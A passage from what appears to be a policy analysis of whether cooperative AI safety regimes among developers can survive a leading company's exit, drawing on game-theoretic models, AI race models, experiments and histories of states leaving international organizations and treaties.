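A follower in the provision regime is also tempted to cheat. If it withholds its contribution of 10, it loses only the 4 it would have got back, so it gains 6 that round, with or without the leader. If the developers interacted only once, no follower would contribute.

Followers who meet repeatedly can threaten to stop cooperating. Suppose that cooperation ends for good after anyone fails to contribute. A follower then chooses between one large payoff from cheating and a long series of moderate payoffs from cooperating. Its choice depends on its discount factor δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. If cooperating brings C every round, and cheating brings D once and nothing afterwards, the follower cooperates when C/(1 − δ) ≥ D, or equivalently when δ ≥ 1 − C/D.

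With the leader present, a follower can earn 18 a round by cooperating or 24 once by cheating, so it needs a discount factor of at least 0.25 to cooperate. Once the leader has gone, the payoffs fall to 6 a round and 12 once, and the follower needs at least 0.5. A company with a discount factor of 0.4 would therefore contribute its share under the leader and cheat afterwards, even under the same rules. In the restraint regime, no discount factor is high enough, because the follower would lose in each future round of cooperation.

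The figure of 0.25 assumes that the leader would also stop contributing after a follower cheated. But the leader gains 2 a round by contributing alone, so the followers may doubt this threat. If they expect the leader to keep contributing, a follower that cheats gets 24 once and then 12 a round without contributing, and cooperation requires a discount factor of 0.5 even while the leader is present. The leader's exit then doesn't increase the patience the followers need, because a leader that always contributes does nothing to deter cheating. Stone and colleagues similarly find that a hegemon's threats become less credible as it grows, because the smaller members' contributions matter less to it.

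Repetition helps much less if there are only a few rounds. In a round that everyone knows to be the last, there is no future cooperation to lose, so everybody cheats. Since they all expect this, they also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first. If the end is uncertain, the chance that the game will stop makes future payoffs count for less, just as impatience does. Suppose a follower values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year, but thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will have won the race by then. Its effective discount factor is 0.45, which is high enough for it to cooperate under a leader that would punish cheats but too low once that leader has gone. AI developers who expect the decisive advance within two or three generations of models are in roughly this position.

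More frequent inspections make cooperation easier because a cheater gains less before the others respond. Faster model improvement makes it harder if inspections stay the same, because more of the race takes place between inspections. In the provision example, a follower that could cheat for two rounds before anyone noticed would need a discount factor of about 0.71 instead of 0.5 to keep cooperating. In Stone and colleagues' model, paying for an international institution lets the members change course every round instead of every other round, and larger leaders are more inclined to pay for one. Embedded evaluators could also help members of an AI safety regime react faster, but the followers would have to arrange and pay for them without the leader's help.

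### How many members will stay

Even patient members may not stay, because each would prefer to leave the cooperating to the others. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined agreements that no court or government can enforce. Such an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He concluded that when many countries share a resource, these agreements can do little better than no agreement.

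The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a version of the model in which ten identical countries share a pollution problem and may freely join or leave an agreement to reduce it. Signatories choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A country's net benefit is 10 times the total cut in pollution, minus one eighth of the square of its own cut.

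| Countries that sign | Each signatory's net benefit | Each outsider's net benefit | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

If four countries have signed, each gets 5,600. A member would get 6,200 as an outsider to an agreement of three, so one leaves. If three have signed, each gets 4,600 and would get the same after leaving, so none has a reason to leave. The agreement therefore settles at three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gain. The only penalty for leaving is that the remaining signatories cut their pollution by less, and in a large group this penalty is too small to keep anyone in.

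The number three comes from the particular formula, and under other assumptions about costs and benefits, the stable number ranges from no countries to all of them. But Barrett found that large agreements tend to last only where there is little to gain from them. In a repeated version that the FAO also describes, the number of countries that could sustain full cooperation rose from 67 to 102 as a measure of the gain fell by more than half.

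This is less discouraging for AI because it has few frontier developers. With four identical members instead of ten, the same formula still gives an agreement of three, but those three achieve two thirds of the possible gain. The model has no leader, so it describes roughly equal followers after a leader has left. It doesn't include an unrestrained rival taking their customers, so it fits a provision regime better.

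Barrett later questioned the threat to end cooperation for good. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), members can renegotiate, so a punishment deters cheating only if the others would still want to carry it out when the time came. In the invented provision regime, suppose one of the four followers cheats for a round and then offers to make amends by paying while the other three withhold. Each of the three would receive 4 without paying, but would get 6 if they forgave the cheat and all four went back to cooperating. They would rather forgive, and a follower that expects this has little to fear from cheating. With only three followers, forgiveness would be worth 2 to each, so the other two would prefer to collect their 4 and the threat would be credible. On this stricter test, three followers can keep the laboratory going, but four can't all be held to paying, however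 patient they are, so the likely result is three members and a free rider.

Barrett warned against carelessly applying the theory to companies. If companies can legally cooperate, they can write a contract and ask a court to enforce it, which states can't do. If cooperation is illegal, they may be unable to negotiate openly. An AI safety agreement could be legal or illegal, depending on what the companies agree to and where.

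### Leaders who expect to be overtaken

These models take the leader's exit as given. Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas (2025), in *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*, instead ask when a leader would keep rules that restrain it. In their model, one country leads in each period and alone decides whether trade is based on rules or power. When it is based on power, large countries use their size to get better terms from small ones. The leader bears a cost to set up rules, but not to keep or scrap them.

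A leader prefers rules if it is a hegemon, so strong that without them small countries would refuse to deal with it for fear of exploitation. A leader that is merely dominant can exploit the others without frightening them away, so in the short run it prefers to rely on its power.

Carvalho and colleagues find that only a hegemon creates rules. A country that is dominant but not yet a hegemon always does better by waiting. If it is still dominant in the next period, it has had another period of power. If it has become a hegemon, it can create the rules then. If another country has overtaken it, that country faces the same choice, and would create the rules itself if doing so were worthwhile for a dominant country. This supports Kindleberger's claim that a regime needs a hegemon to get started.

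A dominant country may nevertheless keep rules it has inherited, because it expects to need their protection later. In the paper's numerical example, every country gets 1 under rules, while under power a dominant country gets 1.1 and a subordinate one gets 0.8. If two countries swapped places every period, the current leader would gain 0.1 in the first period after scrapping the rules, lose 0.2 in the next, and keep alternating between the two. It would keep the rules if its discount factor were above 0.5. If it expected to lead almost indefinitely, the 0.2 loss would hardly matter. When Carvalho and colleagues raised the chance of a dominant country keeping its position from 10 per cent to 99 per cent a period, almost no conditions remained under which rules could last.

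Setting up the rules must also take a moderate amount of resources. If it takes too much, not even a hegemon will do it. If it takes very little, dominant countries scrap the rules whenever it suits them, knowing that the next hegemon can easily bring them back. When two leaders are of similar size and either could uphold the rules alone, each is tempted to leave the job to the other, so the rules sometimes fail. A group of smaller countries can uphold them more easily because none of its members gains much from exploiting the rest.

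In AI, this gives developers a selfish reason to stay in a safety regime. A company that has the best models this spring but may be third by winter could want rules that stop the leader from extending its lead. The argument fails if the leader thinks one more burst of rapid development would put it permanently ahead. Carvalho and colleagues tested a version in which choosing power helps a country stay dominant, and found that this doesn't always undermine the rules, because it also makes losing the lead worse. That reasoning applies only if the leader has some real prospect of losing its lead.

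The model shows less about what happens after an exit, because in it a leader that rejects the rules ends them for everyone. The paper does consider a World Trade Organization without its disruptive leader. Excluding that country removes the member most tempted to break the rules, but the others lose the gains from trading with the largest economy, which may make the rules less worth keeping. The paper also considers offering the leader better terms so that it stays. A large enough concession always works, but in the extreme case the rules give a dominant country everything it could have obtained through power.

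### What a race looks like without an agreement

If a restraint regime collapses, the risk depends on how the developers behave in the race that follows. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

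Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety slightly makes a team more likely to win, but makes disaster more likely if it does. These effects balance when safety equals μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. These chances rise to about 67 and 83 per cent if every team knows everyone's capability.

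When capabilities are known, the winner's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again up to 1. At that level the runner-up could win only by cutting its own safety so far that it would rather let the leader succeed. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, while one that is 0.8 ahead chooses 0.8. A large lead can therefore weaken the regime by making the leader's exit more harmful to restrained followers, but it also lowers the risk by giving the leader room to be careful once it is outside. The exit of a leader that is only just ahead is riskier, because neither it nor its closest rival has much room for caution.

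Armstrong and colleagues' result about information seems to conflict with Keohane's view that regimes worked partly by giving members information about each other, but the two concern different kinds of information. The teams in the race model have no agreement to check, so they learn only how close their rivals are. A report that a company is keeping to a limit reassures the others, whereas news that it is a month behind encourages everyone to hurry. Evaluators might therefore do better to publish whether developers comply than exactly how capable their systems are. However, Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and therefore to reach an agreement.

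The model makes strong simplifying assumptions: the race happens once, nobody can slow down partway through, and only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, several companies may build dangerous systems at about the same time, and the followers in a testing regime would know this. The percentages show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

### What people do in laboratories and games

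People often cooperate more than these models predict, and a leader can raise cooperation further. Werner Güth and colleagues (2007), in *Leading by Example With and Without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, studied groups of four. Each player had some money and decided how much to put into a common project that benefited everyone. In some groups, one player contributed first, and the others saw the amount before deciding. These groups contributed more than groups in which everyone decided at once. Contributions rose further when the leader could also exclude a member.

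Having one player lead throughout or having the players take turns made no significant difference. This suggests that a safety regime doesn't need the same company to set the example every year. But when groups could choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, although groups with a leader did much better. A regime that loses its leader may therefore fail to appoint another even if all the members would benefit. The leaders in this experiment went first but were no richer than their followers, so the results concern example and authority, and we can learn little from them about replacing a very large contribution.

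Threshold games deal more directly with whether the remaining contributions are enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg gave each player in ten-person groups 20 chips to keep or contribute. A group that contributed at least 150 chips avoided a large loss. Fear of the loss usually made players cooperate when they knew this threshold, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200.

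A known threshold makes each player's contribution feel necessary, because one player's shortfall could make the whole group fail. The threshold also determines whether the group can still succeed after a member leaves. If one of the ten equal players left, the other nine would still have 180 chips and could reach the threshold of 150 by each giving a little more. If a single large player held 60 of the 200 chips, its departure would leave 140, too few to reach the threshold even if everyone gave everything. With AI, nobody knows how much safety work is sufficient or at what level of capability a limit must apply. The company with the best models probably has the best evidence on both, so its exit could make the threshold more uncertain as well as harder to reach.

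The players in such experiments are mostly students, who play for modest sums over an hour or two. The experiments can show whether seeing someone else contribute first changes behaviour when everything else stays the same, but not how a company would act when its investors expect growth, its staff can leave for a rival and its government has its own views. Being too generous may put a company out of business, while a student would only take home less money. A large developer can also lobby to change the rules, which students have to accept.

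Role-playing games include more of this detail but give up the controlled comparison. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising* held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies trying to build radically transformative AI. An independent interviewer then asked the three lead facilitators what patterns they remembered from almost 200 hours of play.

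They recalled that the companies usually ended up in a race, and that the companies stressed safety to governments while often giving it low priority internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government partnered with the companies or nationalised them. Even when the players had agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other. Companies tended to side with their home governments, and the losing bloc often used military action to stop the other from deploying its system. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so there was no single winner.

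This fits the security version of hegemonic stability theory, in which rivals won't hold back while another pulls ahead. It also suggests that developers would struggle to maintain a restraint regime on their own. But the sessions had no comparison group, such as games in which the leader stayed in an agreement that it left in other games. The game's designers set it up as a race, so it isn't surprising that players raced. The facilitators were also recalling sessions they had run themselves, and dramatic endings are easier to remember.

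Players can also misjudge the people they portray. The facilitators noticed that even American participants found it hard to switch quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. Playing the head of an AI company who must decide whether to give up a lead is probably no easier, especially for someone whose own job doesn't depend on the outcome.

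## Statistical studies of withdrawal from international organizations

States have founded more than five hundred international organizations since 1815 and have left them several hundred times, so political scientists can compare the organizations that lost members with the ones that didn't. They need such comparisons because they can't observe how an organization that lost its strongest member would have done if that member had stayed.

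### How often states leave, and why

Inken von Borzyskowski of Oxford and Felicity Vabulas of Pepperdine University have collected much of the data on exits. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) they count 488 exits since 1914. Good Authority, a political science site, divides the exits up to 2022 into 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions, in which the other members shut a state out, often after a coup. The withdrawals involved 127 countries but only 90 organizations, about 17 per cent of the total.

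Exits from treaties are concentrated too. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer reports in *Terminating Treaties* (2012) that 5,416 multilateral agreements had 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004. All of these were from just 191 agreements, an average of about eight each.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas' first large study (2019) covered 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. According to their summary in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), states mainly left when their preferences had diverged from other members' or when other states had left. They rarely left because they thought the organization no longer served its purpose, and nationalism made no difference. The link between exits suggests that a leader's departure from a regime could lead others to leave. But the study covers exits in general, not leaders' exits in particular, and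 several members may leave for the same outside reason rather than because one of them left.

Their later book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), treats leaving an organization, or threatening to leave, as a costly way for a state to negotiate reform. About 40 per cent of the states that withdraw later rejoin. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) count more than 120 threats to leave regional organizations since 1945, against just over 50 exits.

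Withdrawal harms a state's other dealings. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite Zorzeta Bakaki and Tobias Böhmelt's finding that states that quit economic organizations were less likely to make bilateral trade agreements the following year, and Averell Schmidt's finding that other governments ratify fewer treaties with a state that has withdrawn from one. These findings support Keohane's argument about reputation, although a superpower or a company with the best models may care less about its reputation than an average state does.

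### How many organizations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* tracks 561 intergovernmental organizations created between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. Those with large and varied memberships tended to last longer. Her follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. Neither study isolates the effect of losing a leading member.

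Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra studied the design of organizations instead, using more than 70 of them over the same two centuries. They found that organizations with large secretariats were less likely to die, and they think this is because a large staff copes better with outside pressure. Another explanation may be that governments pay for a large staff only where they already value the organization. Size does not guarantee survival, since *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that 21 major organizations had died since 1815, though at a much lower rate than minor ones. An AI safety arrangement such as the White House accord has neither a large staff nor a large membership to protect it.

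In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classified international economic organizations since 1950 and found about 52 per cent alive, 10 per cent essentially dead and 38 per cent "zombies", which continue to operate but achieve little. A study that recorded only whether organizations still existed would therefore count the zombies as survivors, and they would make up about four in ten of the total. Gray found that organizations did better when their secretariats could attract talented staff and act with some independence. She didn't test what happens when a leader leaves, but her results suggest that its exit could weaken an organization without closing it, if the best staff also leave. In a 2026 policy brief, Gray proposes comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record, which would detect this kind of decline sooner.

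### When a founder or a powerful member leaves

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas' 2024 study comes closest to testing hegemonic stability theory on a large sample. It covers 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organization counts as dead if it falls below three members, holds no plenary meeting for ten years or dissolves its secretariat. One that merges with another or is replaced by a successor doesn't count as dead, which is one reason the death rate is lower than the one Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found.

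They used a survival model, which estimates how much an event raises or lowers an organization's chance of dying in a given year if it has lasted until then. The model also controls for region, purpose, size and the two world wars. The table converts their main estimates into multiples of the normal risk, with 95 per cent ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Who announces an exit | Risk of death, as a multiple of normal | 95 per cent range |
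|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| Each additional member leaving in the same year | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.5 |
| A founding member | 5.3 | 1.4 to 19.6 |
| An economically powerful member | Almost 0 | Not meaningful |

They conclude from the first two rows that withdrawals generally don't kill organizations, even when several members leave together. The ranges are too wide to support that conclusion. The data are consistent with an ordinary member's exit cutting the risk by more than half or multiplying it by six. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft of the study, reached the opposite conclusion about several members leaving together.

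The surprising estimate in the last row is weak evidence that a powerful member's departure almost eliminates an organization's risk of dying in the following year. Models usually produce estimates this extreme when a category contains no deaths, which is roughly what chance would predict here. Powerful members withdrew 100 times, and 0.7 per cent of organizations die in an average year, so we would expect fewer than one death in the year after those exits. Even if each exit had doubled the risk, there would still have been about a one in four chance of seeing no deaths. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods.

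The raw counts are more informative. Powerful members left 51 organizations, of which 44 survived, five died, and two fit neither group. A powerful member's exit therefore does not normally end an organization. In some cases the remaining members helped make up for the loss. The UN's industrial development agency lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the 1990s. The agency cut staff and reorganized, Britain and Germany decided to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland offered extra money.

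Three of the five organizations that died were commodity organizations, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe as limiting members through price and supply quotas. One of them, the International Bauxite Association, dissolved after losing Australia, which produced 30 per cent of the world's bauxite. Supply limits are a form of restraint, so the pattern fits the prediction that a leader's exit harms restraint regimes more than provision regimes. Three cases can't establish this, especially since governments were turning against such quotas anyway.

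"Powerful" is also a loose category. It covers any state whose economy ranks in the top fifth of an organization's members, or in the top three. In a body with 150 members, that is 30 states. South Africa's departure from the UN's food agency counts as a powerful member's exit, although South Africa was never that agency's leader. The study therefore doesn't isolate the exit of the most powerful member. The closest evidence is its list of the 12 organizations that the United States left between 1919 and 2011. The paper states that none of them died, but elsewhere it gives the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which died in 1990, as an example of death after a powerful member's exit.

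The result for founders is stronger, with the yearly risk rising from about 0.7 per cent to nearly 4 per cent after one withdraws. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that an organization loses legitimacy when a founder leaves. The leading developer in an AI safety regime would probably be both a founder and the most powerful member, so the two results imply opposite outcomes. Neither result is very secure, because both lose statistical significance when withdrawal is dated from a member's departure instead of its announcement.

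The study also leaves out two organizations that were so small that their members' exits effectively ended them. One was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that ended in 1979 when Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left and only Britain remained. Excluding them is sensible if the aim is to separate cause from effect, and the study also includes a version of the analysis that keeps small organizations in. But an agreement among a handful of AI developers would resemble that alliance more than the UN's food agency.

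### Leaders choose when to leave

All these comparisons suffer from selection bias, because the organizations that lost a leader may have differed from the others before it left. For example, leaders may abandon bodies that are already failing. Suppose that 20 out of 100 organizations are failing, and that failing ones have a 50 per cent chance of dying and healthy ones 5 per cent, whether or not the leader leaves. If leaders quit half of the failing ones and a tenth of the healthy ones, 30 per cent of the organizations they left will die, against about 10 per cent of the rest, so exit would appear to nearly triple the death rate even though it had no effect.

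In some cases, the exit of founders and the end of the organization seem to have a common cause. The African organization OCAM, a group of former French colonies, lost three founders in 1974 and ended in 1985, but its members had been arguing about its purpose and about relations with France since soon after it began. Founders also left the Warsaw Pact before it ended, and the end of the Cold War explains both their exit and the pact's end.

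Bargaining creates a bias in the opposite direction. In 1986 the United States, which bought a quarter of the world's coffee, considered leaving the International Coffee Organization but stayed. Observers had doubted that the organization's export quotas could work without it. When a regime would clearly collapse without its leader, the other members have good reason to offer concessions to keep it in, so an exit that would have been fatal never enters the data. The recorded exits come disproportionately from organizations that could survive them, or whose members thought they could.

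Differences in lifespan also distort the results, since an organization that lasts a century gives its members many more chances to leave than one that folds after ten years. That alone could explain why organizations that lost a powerful member died less often than average. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas plausibly suggest that renegotiation and reform may explain why organizations are safer when the leaver later returns, but a similar distortion affects this finding, because a state can rejoin an organization only if it still exists.

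The best test would use exits unrelated to how well the organization was working, such as those that follow a change of government. The 2019 finding that states rarely leave because an organization has stopped working gives some reassurance that exits meet this condition, though governments' reasons are hard to establish. The latest American withdrawals might eventually provide useful evidence. President Trump ordered them in a single memorandum on 7 January 2026, covering dozens of bodies, so the condition of each body probably mattered less than usual. They still weren't random, because the administration chose which bodies to leave.

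It is too early to measure the effects of the withdrawals under the memorandum. United Nations University (2026) published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas' policy brief only eleven weeks after the memorandum, and their main analysis of deaths stops in 2014, with an extension to 2020. Also, under their definition of death, an organization that stopped holding plenary meetings in 2026 but kept its secretariat and members wouldn't count as dead until 2036.

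### Making it easier to leave

States can plan for exits when they write a treaty. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) examined a random sample of 142 international agreements and found that 60 per cent had a withdrawal clause. Helfer reports that human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements didn't. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) used a larger sample and put the share at 70 per cent. Only 13 agreements, around 6 per cent, had no withdrawal clause, no end date and no escape clause (which lets a member temporarily suspend a commitment without leaving).

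Letting members leave can persuade uncertain states to join an agreement, even one meant to last. For example, a country might be equally likely to gain 6 every year from a ten-year agreement or to lose 10 every year. If it can't leave, it expects to lose 20 overall, so it stays out. If it can leave after one bad year, it expects to gain 25. If it must then give a year's notice and sit through a second bad year, it still expects to gain 20, and the other members get a year to prepare.

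Withdrawal clauses most often require twelve or six months' notice, and the departing member's obligations continue until the notice period ends. Koremenos found longer notice periods where members were tempted to cheat, as Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. Agreements that a government might later want to leave tended instead to have longer waiting periods, during which nobody can withdraw. Most of the 142 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's sample had only two parties. Such an agreement ends when one party leaves, so the sample can't show whether the remaining members of a larger agreement would continue without their strongest member.

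*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) tests whether withdrawal terms influenced which environmental agreements states signed, mainly between 2004 and 2014. The sample was 619 agreements with three or more parties. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods for withdrawal, though few such agreements existed. They also preferred the kinds of clause they had signed before, which suggests that habit plays a part as well as calculation. The study does not examine what happens after a leading state leaves.

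In a restraint regime, notice matters mainly because it removes the leaver's head start. In the invented five-developer example, followers that kept to the limit after the leader broke away lost 3 a round. With a round's notice, they could drop their own limits on the same day as the leader and avoid that loss, which would make joining less risky. This works only if the leader keeps to the limit until the notice runs out. Peacock and colleagues point out that states sometimes fail to meet their obligations before they formally withdraw, and a developer that has already decided to leave has a strong incentive to exceed the limit before then.

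## Trade, money, climate and health regimes that lost their leading state

Case histories can show what a departing leader had supplied and how the other members coped without it, which statistics on withdrawals can't. But the leader in nearly all the well-known cases is the United States, so the cases are less independent of each other than they look. They also involve quite different actions. The United States never joined the League of Nations, broke the central promise of the postwar monetary system but remained a member, and formally withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization (WHO).

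### The League of Nations

According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, President Woodrow Wilson was the main architect of the League of Nations. The League's main purpose was collective security, under which members would act together against any state that started a war. The US Senate had to approve American membership and voted on it twice. The second vote, in 1920, was 49 to 35 in favour, seven short of the two thirds that a treaty needs, according to Annenberg Classroom. The League therefore began work without the world's largest economy, and Britain and France had to lead it.

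The League's secretary general, Eric Drummond, still hoped to bring the Americans in. *American membership of the League of Nations* (Tournès, 2017) describes how the League came to work on two levels. Only members took part in collective security, but any country could join technical work on subjects such as health and economics. Between 1922 and 1945, American foundations gave the technical sections about 3.9 million dollars, or 15 per cent of the budget for the sections' activities. The Rockefeller Foundation covered 92 per cent of the 1924 budget of the service that tracked epidemics. It usually committed money for three to five years at a time, while governments decided their contributions every year.

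The League's technical work outlasted its system of collective security. In 1939 the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, praised this work and wanted more of it, according to The Spectator (1939). During the war the League moved its economic staff to Princeton, as The New York Times reported at the time. The League closed in 1946, and the WHO took over its health work.

Collective security failed its main test after Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. The League's members banned loans to Italy, arms sales, nearly all Italian imports and some exports to Italy. Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy* finds that almost every member complied and that the sanctions had little or no effect on the war. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

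The sanctions didn't cover oil, which Italy had to import. A League committee of experts concluded that an oil embargo by the members alone would only make Italy's purchases harder and more expensive, but that it would work if the United States also held its exports to their level before 1935. *America and Oil Sanctions*, a newspaper report of the time, put the American share of Italy's petrol imports in 1934 at only 6.6 per cent. The danger was that American companies would sell more once the members stopped. Similarly, an AI developer outside a capability limit could undermine it even with few customers at first, as long as it can serve the customers that restrained companies turn away.

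But Ristuccia puts much of the blame on Britain and France, which wanted both to punish Italy and to keep it as an ally against Germany. He thinks they could have persuaded the Americans to join an oil embargo, though he admits this is a personal opinion. If he is right, the League lacked second-tier powers willing to act, as well as a leader.

### Gold and coffee

At Bretton Woods in 1944, governments agreed to fix their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange other governments' dollars for gold at 35 dollars an ounce. A country could change its rate only if its economy was in "fundamental disequilibrium" (Ghosh, 2021, *From the History Books*). Governments thus gave up the freedom to devalue whenever it suited them, but they could get emergency loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

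By 1971 foreigners held far more dollars than the United States could exchange for gold. The administration faced rising inflation and feared a run on its gold, according to Ghizoni's *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*. On 15 August President Nixon suspended the exchange of dollars for gold. He called the suspension temporary, and *The end of Bretton Woods* reports that his officials neither intended nor expected to end the exchange-rate system.

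The other governments first tried to repair the system. Chatham House's *Policymakers can learn from Nixon's 'dollar shock'* (2021) recounts that Nixon threatened them with trade barriers unless they raised the value of their currencies, and that his treasury secretary told them the dollar was "our currency, but it's your problem". In December 1971 they agreed on new exchange rates and a gold price of 38 dollars, but the United States didn't resume selling gold. The Economic History Society's *Ending Bretton Woods* says Nixon consistently opposed resuming sales. Humpage's *Smithsonian Agreement* reports that the repaired system collapsed within fifteen months.

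No other country could take over the American promise to exchange dollars for gold, because none had both enough gold and a currency used worldwide. Several European countries tried a smaller version in 1972 by tying their currencies to each other. Britain left within two months, and France left twice in the next four years.

The IMF survived. Its staff circulated a mock requiem for the institution (IMF 2014), but countries in difficulty still needed loans, especially after the oil price shocks. The official history, *IMF History 1972-78* (de Vries 2016), describes new activities and more lending. In 1976 the members rewrote the rules so that a country could tie its currency to anything except gold (World Gold Council, *The Second Amendment to the IMF Articles*). The United States had withdrawn its promise to exchange dollars for gold, but it remained the IMF's largest member. The IMF's history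 therefore shows that a body can keep its provision function after losing its restraint function, but not that the IMF could have managed without American money.

The International Coffee Agreement also depended on enforcement that only the United States could supply on a sufficient scale. From 1963 each exporting member had a quota for its sales to importing members, as Coggins explains. The importers enforced these quotas at their borders. As the largest buyer, the United States did the most enforcement, and its consumers paid the higher prices that resulted from the quotas.

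The quotas didn't apply to sales outside the agreement, so exporters sold their surplus cheaply to non-member countries. The United States wanted to stop this and negotiated for more than a year with Brazil, the biggest producer, without success. The pact then had 74 member countries and regulated 90 per cent of the world's coffee trade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Try to Save Coffee Prices Pact*. In July 1989 the members suspended the quotas. The average price fell from about 116 US cents a pound in 1988 to 53 in 1992, the lowest in twenty years according to Foli's (2015) *International Coffee Agreements and the Elusive Goal of Price Stability*.

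The coffee agreement's quotas ended four months before the Berlin Wall opened, and the United States remained a member of the International Coffee Organization until 1993. Smith (2004) reverses this order in *The Modern Coffee Crisis*, writing that the United States pulled out as the Cold War ended and that the agreement then collapsed. Weaker American support probably contributed to the collapse, as did Brazil's refusal to accept terms that would have kept the United States interested. Producers tried to hold back exports on their own from 1993, but they couldn't get each other to comply, and their association closed in the early 2000s. The International Coffee Organization still exists and publishes statistics. The United States rejoined it in 2005 and left again in 2018, and neither move had much effect on the price of coffee.

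### Two climate agreements

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries, so it was a restraint regime. The United States helped to design it, but in 2001 President George W. Bush refused to ratify it. His refusal nearly prevented the protocol from taking effect, because the countries that ratified had to account for at least 55 per cent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia about 17 per cent, so the remaining countries could reach only about 47 per cent without them.

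The European Union took the lead in saving the protocol, which required large concessions. Negotiators gave Japan, Canada and Russia generous credit for their forests, which made their targets easier to meet. The European Union also backed Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Russia ratified Kyoto in late 2004. An exit can thus give the next most important member the power to demand concessions.

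Every country that remained bound by its Kyoto Protocol target for 2008 to 2012 met it, some by buying credits abroad. But much of the total reduction came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc after 1990, years before the protocol existed. Canada was far above its target and withdrew in 2011, complaining that the protocol covered neither the United States nor China. Canada competes with American companies more directly than Europe does, which may be why it was the first to follow the United States out. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new targets. The second round of limits covered only about 15 per cent of world emissions and did not formally take effect until the day it ended.

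The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires much less of its members. Each country chooses its own target and has to report on its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. President Trump announced the first American exit in 2017. Early members had to wait three years and then give a year's notice, so the exit took effect only in November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Biden in February 2021, after 107 days outside. No other country left in the meantime, but such a short absence did little to test the agreement.

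The second US exit from the Paris Agreement is a harder test. Trump ordered it on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered withdrawal from the parent convention under which the Paris talks take place. No other member had followed the United States out of Paris by then, and the agreement's text gave them no reason to stop. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews a group of arms and environmental treaties that includes Paris. It finds that none has criteria for ending the whole treaty and that their exit rules mainly cover one state leaving.

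The annual climate summit went ahead in Antalya in November 2026 with about 100,000 participants, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026), which argues that the event has become too big to be useful. The Paris regime has clearly survived, but its effect on emissions is much harder to judge.

### Trade judges and a Pacific trade deal

The United States stayed in the WTO but disabled its appeals process. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel decides the dispute, and until 2019 the loser could appeal to a standing Appellate Body of seven judges. American governments complained that the judges created obligations nobody had agreed to. Because every member has to consent to an appointment, the United States could block replacements as judges' terms ended. By December 2019 only one judge was left, so the body could no longer hear new appeals,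 which require three.

A government that loses a case can now appeal to a body with no judges, which prevents the ruling from becoming binding. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel exports. The United States did the same in 2023 after losing cases about its steel tariffs.

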